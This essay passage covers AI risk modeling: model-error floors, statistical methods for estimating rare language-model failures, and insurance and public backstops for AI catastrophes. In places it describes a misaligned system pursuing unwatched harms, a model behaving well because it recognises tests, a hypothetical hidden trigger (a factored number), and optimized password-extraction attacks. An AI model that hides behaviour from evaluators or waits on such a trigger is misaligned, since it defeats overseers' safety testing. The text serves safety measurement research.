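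A model of a scenario can also omit some routes to success. Risk analysts often add a "leak" probability for unmodeled routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the ransomware example, a leak of one percentage point would raise the chance of success from 2% to 3% and increase expected harm by half.

Omissions from a set of scenarios may not be random, because writers tend to imagine variations on what they already know. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might favor harmful actions that people have not imagined and so are not watching for. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice missing scenarios.

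### The chance that the model is wrong

Even a model with a complete list of scenarios can contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that this possibility limits how small a probability anyone should accept from a model. They developed the argument around the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If A means that the model is sound, the probability of a catastrophe is

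P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a billion for human extinction and has a 1% chance of being flawed. The overall risk is then about one in a billion plus 1% of whatever the risk would be if the model were flawed.

| Risk if the model is flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths, out of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
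| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 91 million | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

In the third row, the overall risk is 10,000 times the model's figure. Refining the model until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the overall risk, which cannot fall below the second term. Finding and removing possible flaws would help much more.

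When a model's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, correcting an overestimate could remove at most 8 expected deaths, while correcting an underestimate could add millions. This asymmetry remains even if a flawed model is just as likely to overstate the danger as to understate it.

A better objection is that the argument doesn't establish how high the risk is in the flawed case, and the answer depends entirely on that risk. A flaw in a proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. Someone with separate evidence of safety can reasonably assume a low risk, as in the upper rows. For a new AI system, that evidence may be limited, so the floor is harder to dismiss.

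By the same argument, safety targets from older industries would be difficult to apply to AI. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI, require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. If a risk model has a 1% chance of being flawed, using it to show that an AI system meets a one-in-a-billion limit would require knowing that the risk is below 1 in 10 million even if the model is flawed.

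A second model can lower the floor. If two models each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the third row's 80,000 expected deaths would fall to about 800. The reduction would be much smaller if both models relied on the same experts or left out the same scenarios.

### Validation and coverage

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the state of AI risk models. The central problem was validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to prevent them.

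The participants suggested partial checks. A trial that measures how much an AI system helps novice hackers can test one factor, even if no trial can test the whole chain. Sensitivity analysis, which changes each input in turn, can show which estimates most affect the result. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model can pass such internal checks and still describe the world wrongly.

In the ransomware example, the analysis tests the numbers put into the damage curve but assumes its shape. Doubling the curve's maximum from $5 million to $10 million raises the average damage per attack only from $2.33 million to $3.17 million, so the result looks stable. But a power law with α = 0.65 gives an average of $28 million, and no choice of maximum within a similar range would reveal this.

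Nobody has an objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even for cyberattacks, which have the best data, and there are no past cases of a loss of control over AI. Adding detail may not solve this, because each added factor needs its own estimate and may be correlated with all the others. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs to consider from 10 to 45. Most current models assume the factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

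Many participants expected the field to use several models side by side. Jackson and colleagues argue that models with very different totals can still be useful if they rank precautions in the same order. This is reasonable, but the ranking can also depend on the tail. Suppose one precaution prevents half of the ransomware attacks that cost less than $3 million, and another prevents half of those that cost more. With the PERT curve, the first saves about $17 million a year and the second about $6 million. With a power law of α = 1 and a cap of $10 billion, the first still saves $17 million, but the second saves $51 million. If the tail is in fact this heavy, models that use bounded damage curves like PERT could all produce the same wrong ranking.

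The workshop report also notes that a lower bound may be enough to compare precautions or decide what to study next. But a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound, which a list of scenarios cannot provide.

### Reporting a stressed loss

One response is to publish a second figure beside the expected loss. *R-BED* proposes a requirement to report the stressed loss, which is the damage in a severe but plausible case. Its author has not tested this requirement in practice.

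The argument for estimating the loss from a single scenario is that expected harm does not measure it. The ransomware model's expected harm of $47 million a year does not show whether a company or a government could cope with one attack that costs $5 billion. Analysts can estimate the loss from such an attack using the number of customers, the length of the outage and the cost of repairs, without choosing a tail index. The terrorism exercise produces estimates of this kind.

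However, a stressed loss has no probability attached, and an author can make it as severe or as mild as they like by choosing the scenario. It would help to publish the yearly probability at which the severe case would add as much expected harm as everything already in the model. For the $5 billion attack, that probability is $47 million divided by $5 billion, or about 0.9%. A reader who thinks such an attack is more likely than that would know that most of the expected harm lies outside the model.

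## Experiments that measure rare AI failures

Most inputs to a scenario model come from judgment, but experiments can measure some of them. A researcher defines a failure, such as giving instructions for a poison or writing insecure code, runs the AI system many times and counts how often it fails. This gives a probability of failure per query or task, but it does not measure harm, because the same insecure code might never run or might let an attacker into a bank.

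Even the probability of a rare failure is hard to measure. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate. At that rate, a system that answers a billion queries a day would fail about 300,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once a day would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

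The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the measured failure rate by the number of queries under three definitions of failure. The strictest covers only harmful answers, the next adds answers in which the model did not refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The strictest definition is the most useful for estimating harm, but it leaves the fewest failures to count.

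### Replaying real conversations

The most direct approach is to test a new model on queries that people have sent. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply and generates a new one with the model it plans to release. It measures how often the new replies contain misbehavior, then compares that rate with the rate in real use after the release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested this method on four models and about 1.3 million conversations, and finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the usage data.

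*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that simulating deployment gave better rate estimates than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content. The method was also compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as before. It was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average.

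Replaying conversations also cannot measure very low failure rates. OpenAI notes that in a related test with about 100,000 public conversations, a failure needed a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures a day. To estimate the rates of rarer failures, researchers have to extrapolate or change how they sample.

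### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if someone repeats it thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a test set with no failures can still include queries with a relatively high chance of producing the behavior.

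Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. It assumes that for high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a score falls along a straight line. This is the exponential case of the peaks-over-threshold method, applied to ψ. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

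Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. −ln p then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The straight line implies that it falls by a third of its current value with each further factor of ten in rarity. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, and the riskiest in a billion about 45%.

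To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

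The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 3,000. The method therefore often works well but sometimes fails badly, and a developer with one test set can't tell which has happened. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

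None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and the straight line has to hold over that whole range.

### When the rare queries are of a different kind

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines how extrapolating along the straight line can fail. The tail may curve, so the scores of rarer queries rise faster or slower than the line. The test set may also lack the kind of query that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, but 10 billion prompts in deployment would contain about 100. The ordinary prompts in the test may carry no information about these rare ones.

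They found such errors on prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that a public dataset marks as toxic. They based the risk score on the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of queries at random into a small test set and a larger set that represents later use. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the larger set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

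This training could make a model's failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. In one version of the experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment signal that would raise a query's risk score.

In the main language experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimized attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while the larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error about 60-fold, which makes the error itself about eight times smaller. Training the model directly to leak less reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps, the squared error fell 14-fold, about the same as with ordinary training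 for better performance.

The risk score in the password experiment covered only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a mid-sized model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. This is good evidence that training did not just delay the leak, but the largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial.

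The method also needs many examples that resemble later use. When the small test sets contained only the mildest attacks, training still helped because the larger sets contained the stronger ones. But a type of attack that nobody has thought of is missing from both sets, so training cannot correct for it.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Another approach, importance sampling, draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure less weight. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one, then

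P(failure) = E_q[1{x is a failure} × p(x)/q(x)],

where E_q is an average over answers from the altered model. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in a million under the original and 1 in 100 under the altered version. In 1,000 samples it appears about ten times, and each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimate is 10 × 0.0001/1,000, or 1 in a million. Direct sampling would have needed about a million answers to see it once.

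*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The paper also found that testing a single answer per query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

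A more recent method can estimate lower failure rates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the difference between a model before and after safety training to make the failure common, measures how often it then occurs, and extrapolates back to the original rate. In the paper's main example, a model writes code that compares two secret tokens and sometimes chooses an insecure comparison. Running the model 2,000 times before safety training and 2,000 times after it typically produces no failures, so this cannot show whether the training helped.

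ALE estimated failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000 using up to about 1,000 graded answers. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a nearly constant pace between the amplified model and the original. The method also requires access to both versions of the model, which developers have but outside testers of a commercial system usually do not.

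Importance sampling can give inaccurate estimates when the altered model almost never produces one kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. In the example above, suppose a second kind of harmful answer has a probability of 5 in a million under the original model but only 1 in a billion under the altered one. A thousand samples from the altered model will almost certainly not include it, so the estimate will be 1 in a million when the true rate is 6 in a million. If it does appear once, it counts as 5,000 failures, and the estimated probability is about 5, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The estimate is correct on average only because a huge overestimate occasionally offsets many underestimates, as with averages of heavy-tailed losses.

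In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one, and periodically shift effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. This still depends on recognizing early signs of failure, so a failed answer that looks normal until its last sentence would be hard to find.

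### Estimating risk without a failing example

An AI system that behaves well during tests because it recognizes them might never produce a failure for these methods to reweight. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to use the model's internal structure to estimate the risk instead. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, and a second network that detects such suggestions. Together, they form one network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

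The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates how each layer of the network transforms it. The estimated risk is the probability that the last layer outputs a 1. Suppose the detector reacts only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability can be calculated as (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, even though nobody has seen all 20 active together.

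*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports an early test comparing importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations. The test used small language models and outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Both approaches beat direct sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since reported better results for a simpler problem, untrained networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an estimate computed from the network's weights sometimes had an error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than direct sampling could reach with similar computing effort. ARC expects trained networks to be much harder, because training creates patterns that the current approximation leaves out.

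Independence is a strong assumption. *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, describes a hypothetical model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, 8 in a trillion prompts have all three. At a billion queries a day, that is one catastrophe every 125 days. If the three properties always occur together, there are 200,000 catastrophes a day. The correlation depends on what people write, so even a perfect analysis of the model may not reveal it.

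Such errors can make estimates too high or too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that treating internal activations as independent mainly leads to overestimates, because activations have heavy tails and remain dependent even after a transformation removes their correlations.

The critique also describes a trigger that no realistic test would include. An AI system could plan to behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number that nobody can yet factor. A random input would almost certainly not contain them, so the estimated probability of catastrophe would be close to zero even if the plan were certain to succeed one day. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes human researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, that may become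 clear within 6 to 12 months.

### Changed queries, attackers and simultaneous failures

All these rates apply to a particular set of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they do not study what happens when the distribution changes. A company may test a model as a chat assistant and then let customers connect it to their bank accounts, where the failure rate could be different even if the original estimate was perfect.

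Small changes in wording can also raise the chance of a harmful answer, so the average rate for ordinary users is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can achieve. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in ordinary language, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but it was 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. An attacker who found that version and sent it 2,000 times would have a 95% chance of getting a harmful answer.

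Forecasts of the number of failures usually treat queries as independent, although millions of copies of one model share the same flaws. Suppose a model averages 1,000 failures a day across a billion queries. If the failures are independent, almost every day will have between 900 and 1,100 of them. But the same average could come from a trigger that appears on one day in 1,000, such as a corrupted software update, and makes a million queries fail at once. Tests on an ordinary day would then find no failures, however many queries they included.

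As with clustered attacks, expected harm stays the same unless simultaneous failures make each other worse. A hospital can correct one wrong dose, but it may not cope if its scheduling, pharmacy and backup systems all fail on the same morning.

### What AI adds to a novice's abilities

Some experiments measure what people can do with an AI system's help. The clearest example is the laboratory trial with 153 novices whose results Parry and colleagues compared with forecasts. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly gave some participants access to language models and let the others use only the internet. The success rate was 5.2% for participants with language models, as mentioned earlier, and 6.6% for those with only the internet, which is not a significant difference.

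This result helps bound one factor in a risk model, the chance that a novice with AI can do the laboratory work. The bound is loose because only about nine people succeeded. A rough 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate runs from 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher, so the trial does not exclude a near doubling. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed.

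The average for novices is weak evidence about skilled people, who may account for most of the danger. Suppose 1,000 novices and ten trained biologists want to cause an epidemic. Each novice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and each biologist has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of epidemics is 0.01 from the novices and 0.1 from the biologists. If AI triples the biologists' chances and doesn't help the novices, the total rises from 0.11 to 0.31, but a trial with novices would show no effect. Measuring the effect on biologists would require trials with skilled participants, preferably on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

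### From failure rates to severity

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure a full exceedance curve for AI behavior, which gives the probability that an answer's severity exceeds each threshold. They raise the threshold in steps, estimate the chance that an answer passes each one given that it passed the one before, and multiply these chances. They applied the method to ten open models and two commercial ones, with as few as 200 test queries.

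These experiments measure severity by how long an answer is or how much it repeats itself. Length roughly measures the harm from wasted computing, since longer answers cost more to generate, but it has no such simple relation to deaths or stolen money. Eshra and colleagues also use artificially generated prompts, and warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

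If a system handles N queries a year and fails at rate r, and Z is the harm from one failure, the yearly number of failures that cause harm greater than t is

N × r × P(Z > t | failure).

Most experiments estimate only r, which sets the height of the curve, while the last factor determines its shape. Suppose a system answers a billion queries a day and fails once in a billion, or 365 times a year. Each failure costs between $1,000 and $10 billion, and the costs follow a power law within that range.

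| Tail index | Average cost per failure | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3,000 | $1.1 million |
| 1 | $17,100 | $6.2 million |
| 0.65 | $803,000 | $293 million |

ALE's estimates of failure rates were usually accurate to within a factor of three, and an error that large would change each total by the same factor. The choice of tail index changes each total by a factor of about 270. Better data on the consequences of failures would therefore improve estimates of expected harm more than an even more precise failure rate would.

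Developers could estimate what fraction of AI failures become serious by investigating a random sample of the failures they detect in real use. For each failure, they would record whether anyone acted on the output, which safeguard, if any, stopped it, how many copies of the model failed in the same way, and the final loss. The sample would have to include failures that did no damage, which public incident reports mostly leave out, because the fraction can't be calculated without them. Developers could investigate a larger share of the failures that look dangerous, provided they record each failure's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly.

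The far tail would still be uncertain. Investigators would have to follow up about 30,000 randomly chosen failures, and find no loss above $1 million, to exclude at the 95% level the possibility that more than 1 failure in 10,000 leads to such a loss. Experiments in isolated copies of real computer networks could measure how far an AI agent's mistake spreads before someone stops it, and whether a failure that disables one machine usually stops there or goes on to disable thousands. Assumptions about the tail need to be based on this kind of knowledge about mechanisms.

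## Insurance cover and legal thresholds

An insurer must set a price for covering AI failures before anyone knows how bad they can get. Insurers usually cover large risks in layers. A contract might pay nothing on the first $10 billion of a loss, all of the next $40 billion, and nothing beyond that. The loss at which payment begins, here $10 billion, is called the attachment point, and the most the contract can pay, here $40 billion, is called the limit.

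### The price of a layer

If the loss is X, an insurer that covers the layer from a to b pays nothing when X is below a, X − a when X is between a and b, and b − a when X is larger. The payment is greater than some amount s, for any s below the limit, exactly when X is greater than a + s. The area formula therefore gives

expected payment = ∫₀^(b−a) P(X > a + s) ds = ∫_a^b P(X > t) dt,

which is the area under the exceedance curve between a and b.

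Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that AI causes a loss of at least $1 billion, with a power-law tail above that and a cap of $10 trillion. The table gives the expected yearly loss in each layer, in millions of dollars.

| Layer | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 13.7 | 23.0 | 43.2 |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 3.5 | 16.1 | 78.2 |
| $50 billion to $1 trillion | 2.2 | 30.0 | 491.0 |
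| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 0.4 | 23.0 | 1,367.5 |
| Total above $1 billion | 19.8 | 92.1 | 1,980 |
| Share above $50 billion | 13% | 58% | 94% |

Underwriters who disagree about the tail can still do business in the lower layers. For losses between $1 billion and $2 billion, the three expected losses are $5.9 million, $6.9 million and $8.3 million. For the whole range from $1 billion to $50 billion, they run from $17 million to $121 million, a factor of seven, and above $50 billion they differ by a factor of about 700.

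### Capital and tail value at risk

Premiums are higher than expected losses because an insurer must also be able to pay in a bad year. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) sets out the two standard conditions and applies them to software subscriptions. Premiums must cover expected claims plus a safety margin, and the insurer must hold enough reserves to keep the chance of a shortfall below a chosen level. According to Trout and colleagues, solvency rules typically use a loss exceeded once in 200 years.

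That loss is the 99.5% value at risk. It marks where the worst 0.5% of years begin but is unaffected by how bad those years are. Tail value at risk is the average loss in those years. If v is the value at risk and the curve has no jump there,

tail value at risk = v + (1/0.005) × ∫_v^∞ P(X > t) dt.

Each of the worst years has a loss of at least v. The area beyond v is the average excess over v across all years. Dividing it by 0.005 gives the average excess in the worst years alone.

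| Tail index | Value at risk (99.5%) | Tail value at risk (99.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 1 | $2 billion | $19 billion |
| 0.5 | $4 billion | $396 billion |

An insurer with no other business that held $2 billion against this risk would meet the 1-in-200 standard if α = 1. In the years when it failed, the average loss would be $19 billion. Tail value at risk reflects the size of those losses, but calculating it requires an assumption about the tail. The first column of results varies by a factor of 2.5 and the second by a factor of 84.

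Premiums must cover the cost of capital as well as the expected loss. Suppose investors put up the whole $40 billion for the layer from $10 billion to $50 billion, and want 2% a year, or $800 million, on top of the expected loss for putting it at risk. The premium is then $804 million, $816 million or $878 million for the three tail indices, a difference of only 9% even though the expected loss differs by a factor of 22. Insurers can often charge less, because the same capital also backs other risks, such as hurricanes and car crashes, that seldom cause large losses at the same time.

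Insurers add a further margin for ambiguity about the tail. An underwriter who considers the three values of α equally likely would put the expected loss above $50 billion at $638 million a year, compared with $53 million for α = 1. Competition gives insurers more reason to be cautious, because the one that wins a contract is often the one that most underestimated the tail. Customers also know more about their own safeguards than insurers do. Trout and colleagues point to a test in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability, and the amount they got varied widely between companies. If all these companies paid the same premium, the careful ones would have the most reason to drop out.

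### When pooling fails

Ordinary insurance works because independent losses average out. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $100 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $10 million, so an insurer with $130 million could pay every claim in more than 99% of years. Gomes gives the general rule that, for independent risks, the spread of total claims relative to their average falls with the square root of the number of customers.

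Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that hits them all. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer needs $10 billion to pay the claims if the flaw occurs. Real portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

A policy limit caps the size of each claim but not the number of claims that arrive together. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. This exclusion is hard to enforce because establishing whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault requires detailed logs, and perhaps rerunning the same prompts on the model alone. The exclusion also removes cover for the event that would hurt the most customers at once.

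Pooling can fail even when the losses are independent. A very large total loss usually comes from one very large loss, so the chance that n contracts together lose more than t is about n × P(X > t). The capital needed on top of expected claims then grows roughly as n^(1/α). If an insurer without policy limits or a cap goes from one contract to 100, the capital needed grows about 22-fold when α = 1.5, so the capital per contract falls by nearly four fifths. When α = 1, the capital needed grows 100-fold and the capital per contract stays the same. When α = 0.5, the capital needed grows 10,000-fold and the capital per contract rises a hundredfold, so the insurer would be safer with fewer customers.

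Policy limits help here because they cap the insurer's loss on each contract. Any loss above the limit falls on the customer or the people the customer harms.

### Cover for AI in 2026

Much of the existing cover is accidental. Trout and colleagues say that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, such as general liability and cyber insurance. The industry calls this silent coverage. Insurers didn't set a price for it, so the premiums don't show what they think of AI.

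Insurers have begun to write exclusions into these policies. Some specialist insurers also decline some AI risks. Futurism reported in November 2025 that Mosaic, which insures some software with AI built in, would not cover the risks of large language models. Dennis Bertram, its head of cyber insurance for Europe, called them "too much of a black box". *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a market for AI insurance.

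A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI lists start-ups that help insurers price AI risk or offer dedicated cover, including Armilla AI, Testudo and the author's own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. There seems to be demand for AI insurance. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over 90% of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it.

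Semafor compared the shortage of cover for AI companies with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers had little history to go on and took large losses. Cyber insurers mostly adapted by raising premiums, narrowing the cover and using more data. Trout and colleagues doubt that AI insurers can wait for data in the same way, because the systems change faster than claims come in. They would rather insurers based premiums on tests of each system, and they think cover with limits in the billions is achievable for AI agents by 2030.

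They are much less hopeful about catastrophes. They expect private markets to provide limited cover for AI losses below $50 billion, such as those from an outage at a major supplier, and virtually none above that. For comparison, they estimate US losses at some tens of billions of dollars from the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, about $150 billion from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and about $20 trillion from Covid-19.

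The $50 billion line is a rule of thumb. It deserves some weight because staff of QBE, Generali and Aon contributed to the report, though not every contributor endorses every claim. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the optimistic half of the forecast. On the example's curve, full cover up to $50 billion would leave between 13% and 94% of the expected loss above $1 billion uninsured.

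Insurers can also add to the harm by suddenly withdrawing cover. After the 2001 attacks, they excluded terrorism from many policies. Banks and aircraft owners required that cover, so construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers, customers and investors all pulled back. Anyone drawing an exceedance curve in dollars has to decide whether X includes such losses, which would move this event to the right by more than a factor of ten.

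### Anthropic's prospectus

In the IPO prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

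Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover one loss in full, its $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used in training. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. The settlement is about 3% of the $50 billion at which Trout and colleagues expect private cover to run out.

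The warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence about the tail, because companies must tell investors what could go wrong and have good legal reasons to list remote dangers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts over 90 pages of risk factors and says no other company in modern history has gone to such extremes. The length shows that Anthropic's lawyers took the subject seriously, but the warning doesn't include a probability.

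The share price also gives little information about the far tail. Anthropic priced the offering on November 18 at $83 a share, and its own part of the sale comes to about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers had the warnings, but shareholders can lose only what they paid, so once a disaster has made the shares worthless, any further losses don't matter to them. Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and would be liable for every loss in the example. Its shareholders would never pay the part of the expected loss beyond $500 billion, which is 4% of the total above $1 billion if α = 1.5, 33% if α = 1 and 78% if α = 0.5.

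This also weakens the company's reason to buy insurance or prevent the largest disasters. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, would let courts award extra damages after a near miss, so that a company pays in advance for the uninsurable catastrophe it risked. The proposal rightly targets the tail of the loss distribution, but a court would have to estimate the expected loss there, and two honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of hundreds.

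### A mutual insurer and a public backstop

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. With their own money at stake, members would enforce safety standards, review each other's incidents and pay for shared research. Trout and colleagues make the same proposal and model it on nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant operators set up an inspection body supported by a mutual insurer, which charged lower premiums for good performance. Serious incidents then became much rarer.

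An AI mutual would be a limited way to finance losses, because a handful of leading developers is too few to average losses out well. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would still pay $4 billion. A disaster bad enough to empty the fund might also frighten customers away from all five. The stronger argument for a mutual is that it could help prevent losses, since members know the technology better than an outside insurer does and each would lose money from the others' carelessness. But it is hard to predict whether they would discipline a competitor or agree to go easy on one another.

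Catastrophe bonds are another source of money. Investors put up the full amount at the start, earn a high rate of interest and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market. Some researchers hope that bond prices would show what investors believe about AI catastrophes, but investors would first need costly expert assessments of the risk.

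Only governments have enough money to cover losses above some level. The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, under which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a US nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. If the same layers applied to the example, counting only losses of at least $1 billion, the government's share of the expected loss would be 18%, 65% or 97%, depending on α.

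Trout and colleagues mention that Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest net profit. This is weaker evidence for a backstop than it seems, because a government could collect small fees for decades and believe it was making money even if the fees were below its expected losses. With α = 0.5, the layer above $13.5 billion in the example has an expected cost of about $1.9 billion a year, yet there is an 83% chance of no payment in 69 years, the age of the Act.

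A free backstop gives companies less reason to avoid tail losses, because they don't pay for them. Trout and colleagues see some evidence of this in the federal terrorism insurance program, which they call a straight subsidy. For AI, they suggest that the government ask for security measures, transparency and perhaps premiums in return. They also argue that the government is the insurer of last resort whether or not it passes a law, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. That seems right, and it is a reason to settle the conditions beforehand.

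### What prices and refusals reveal

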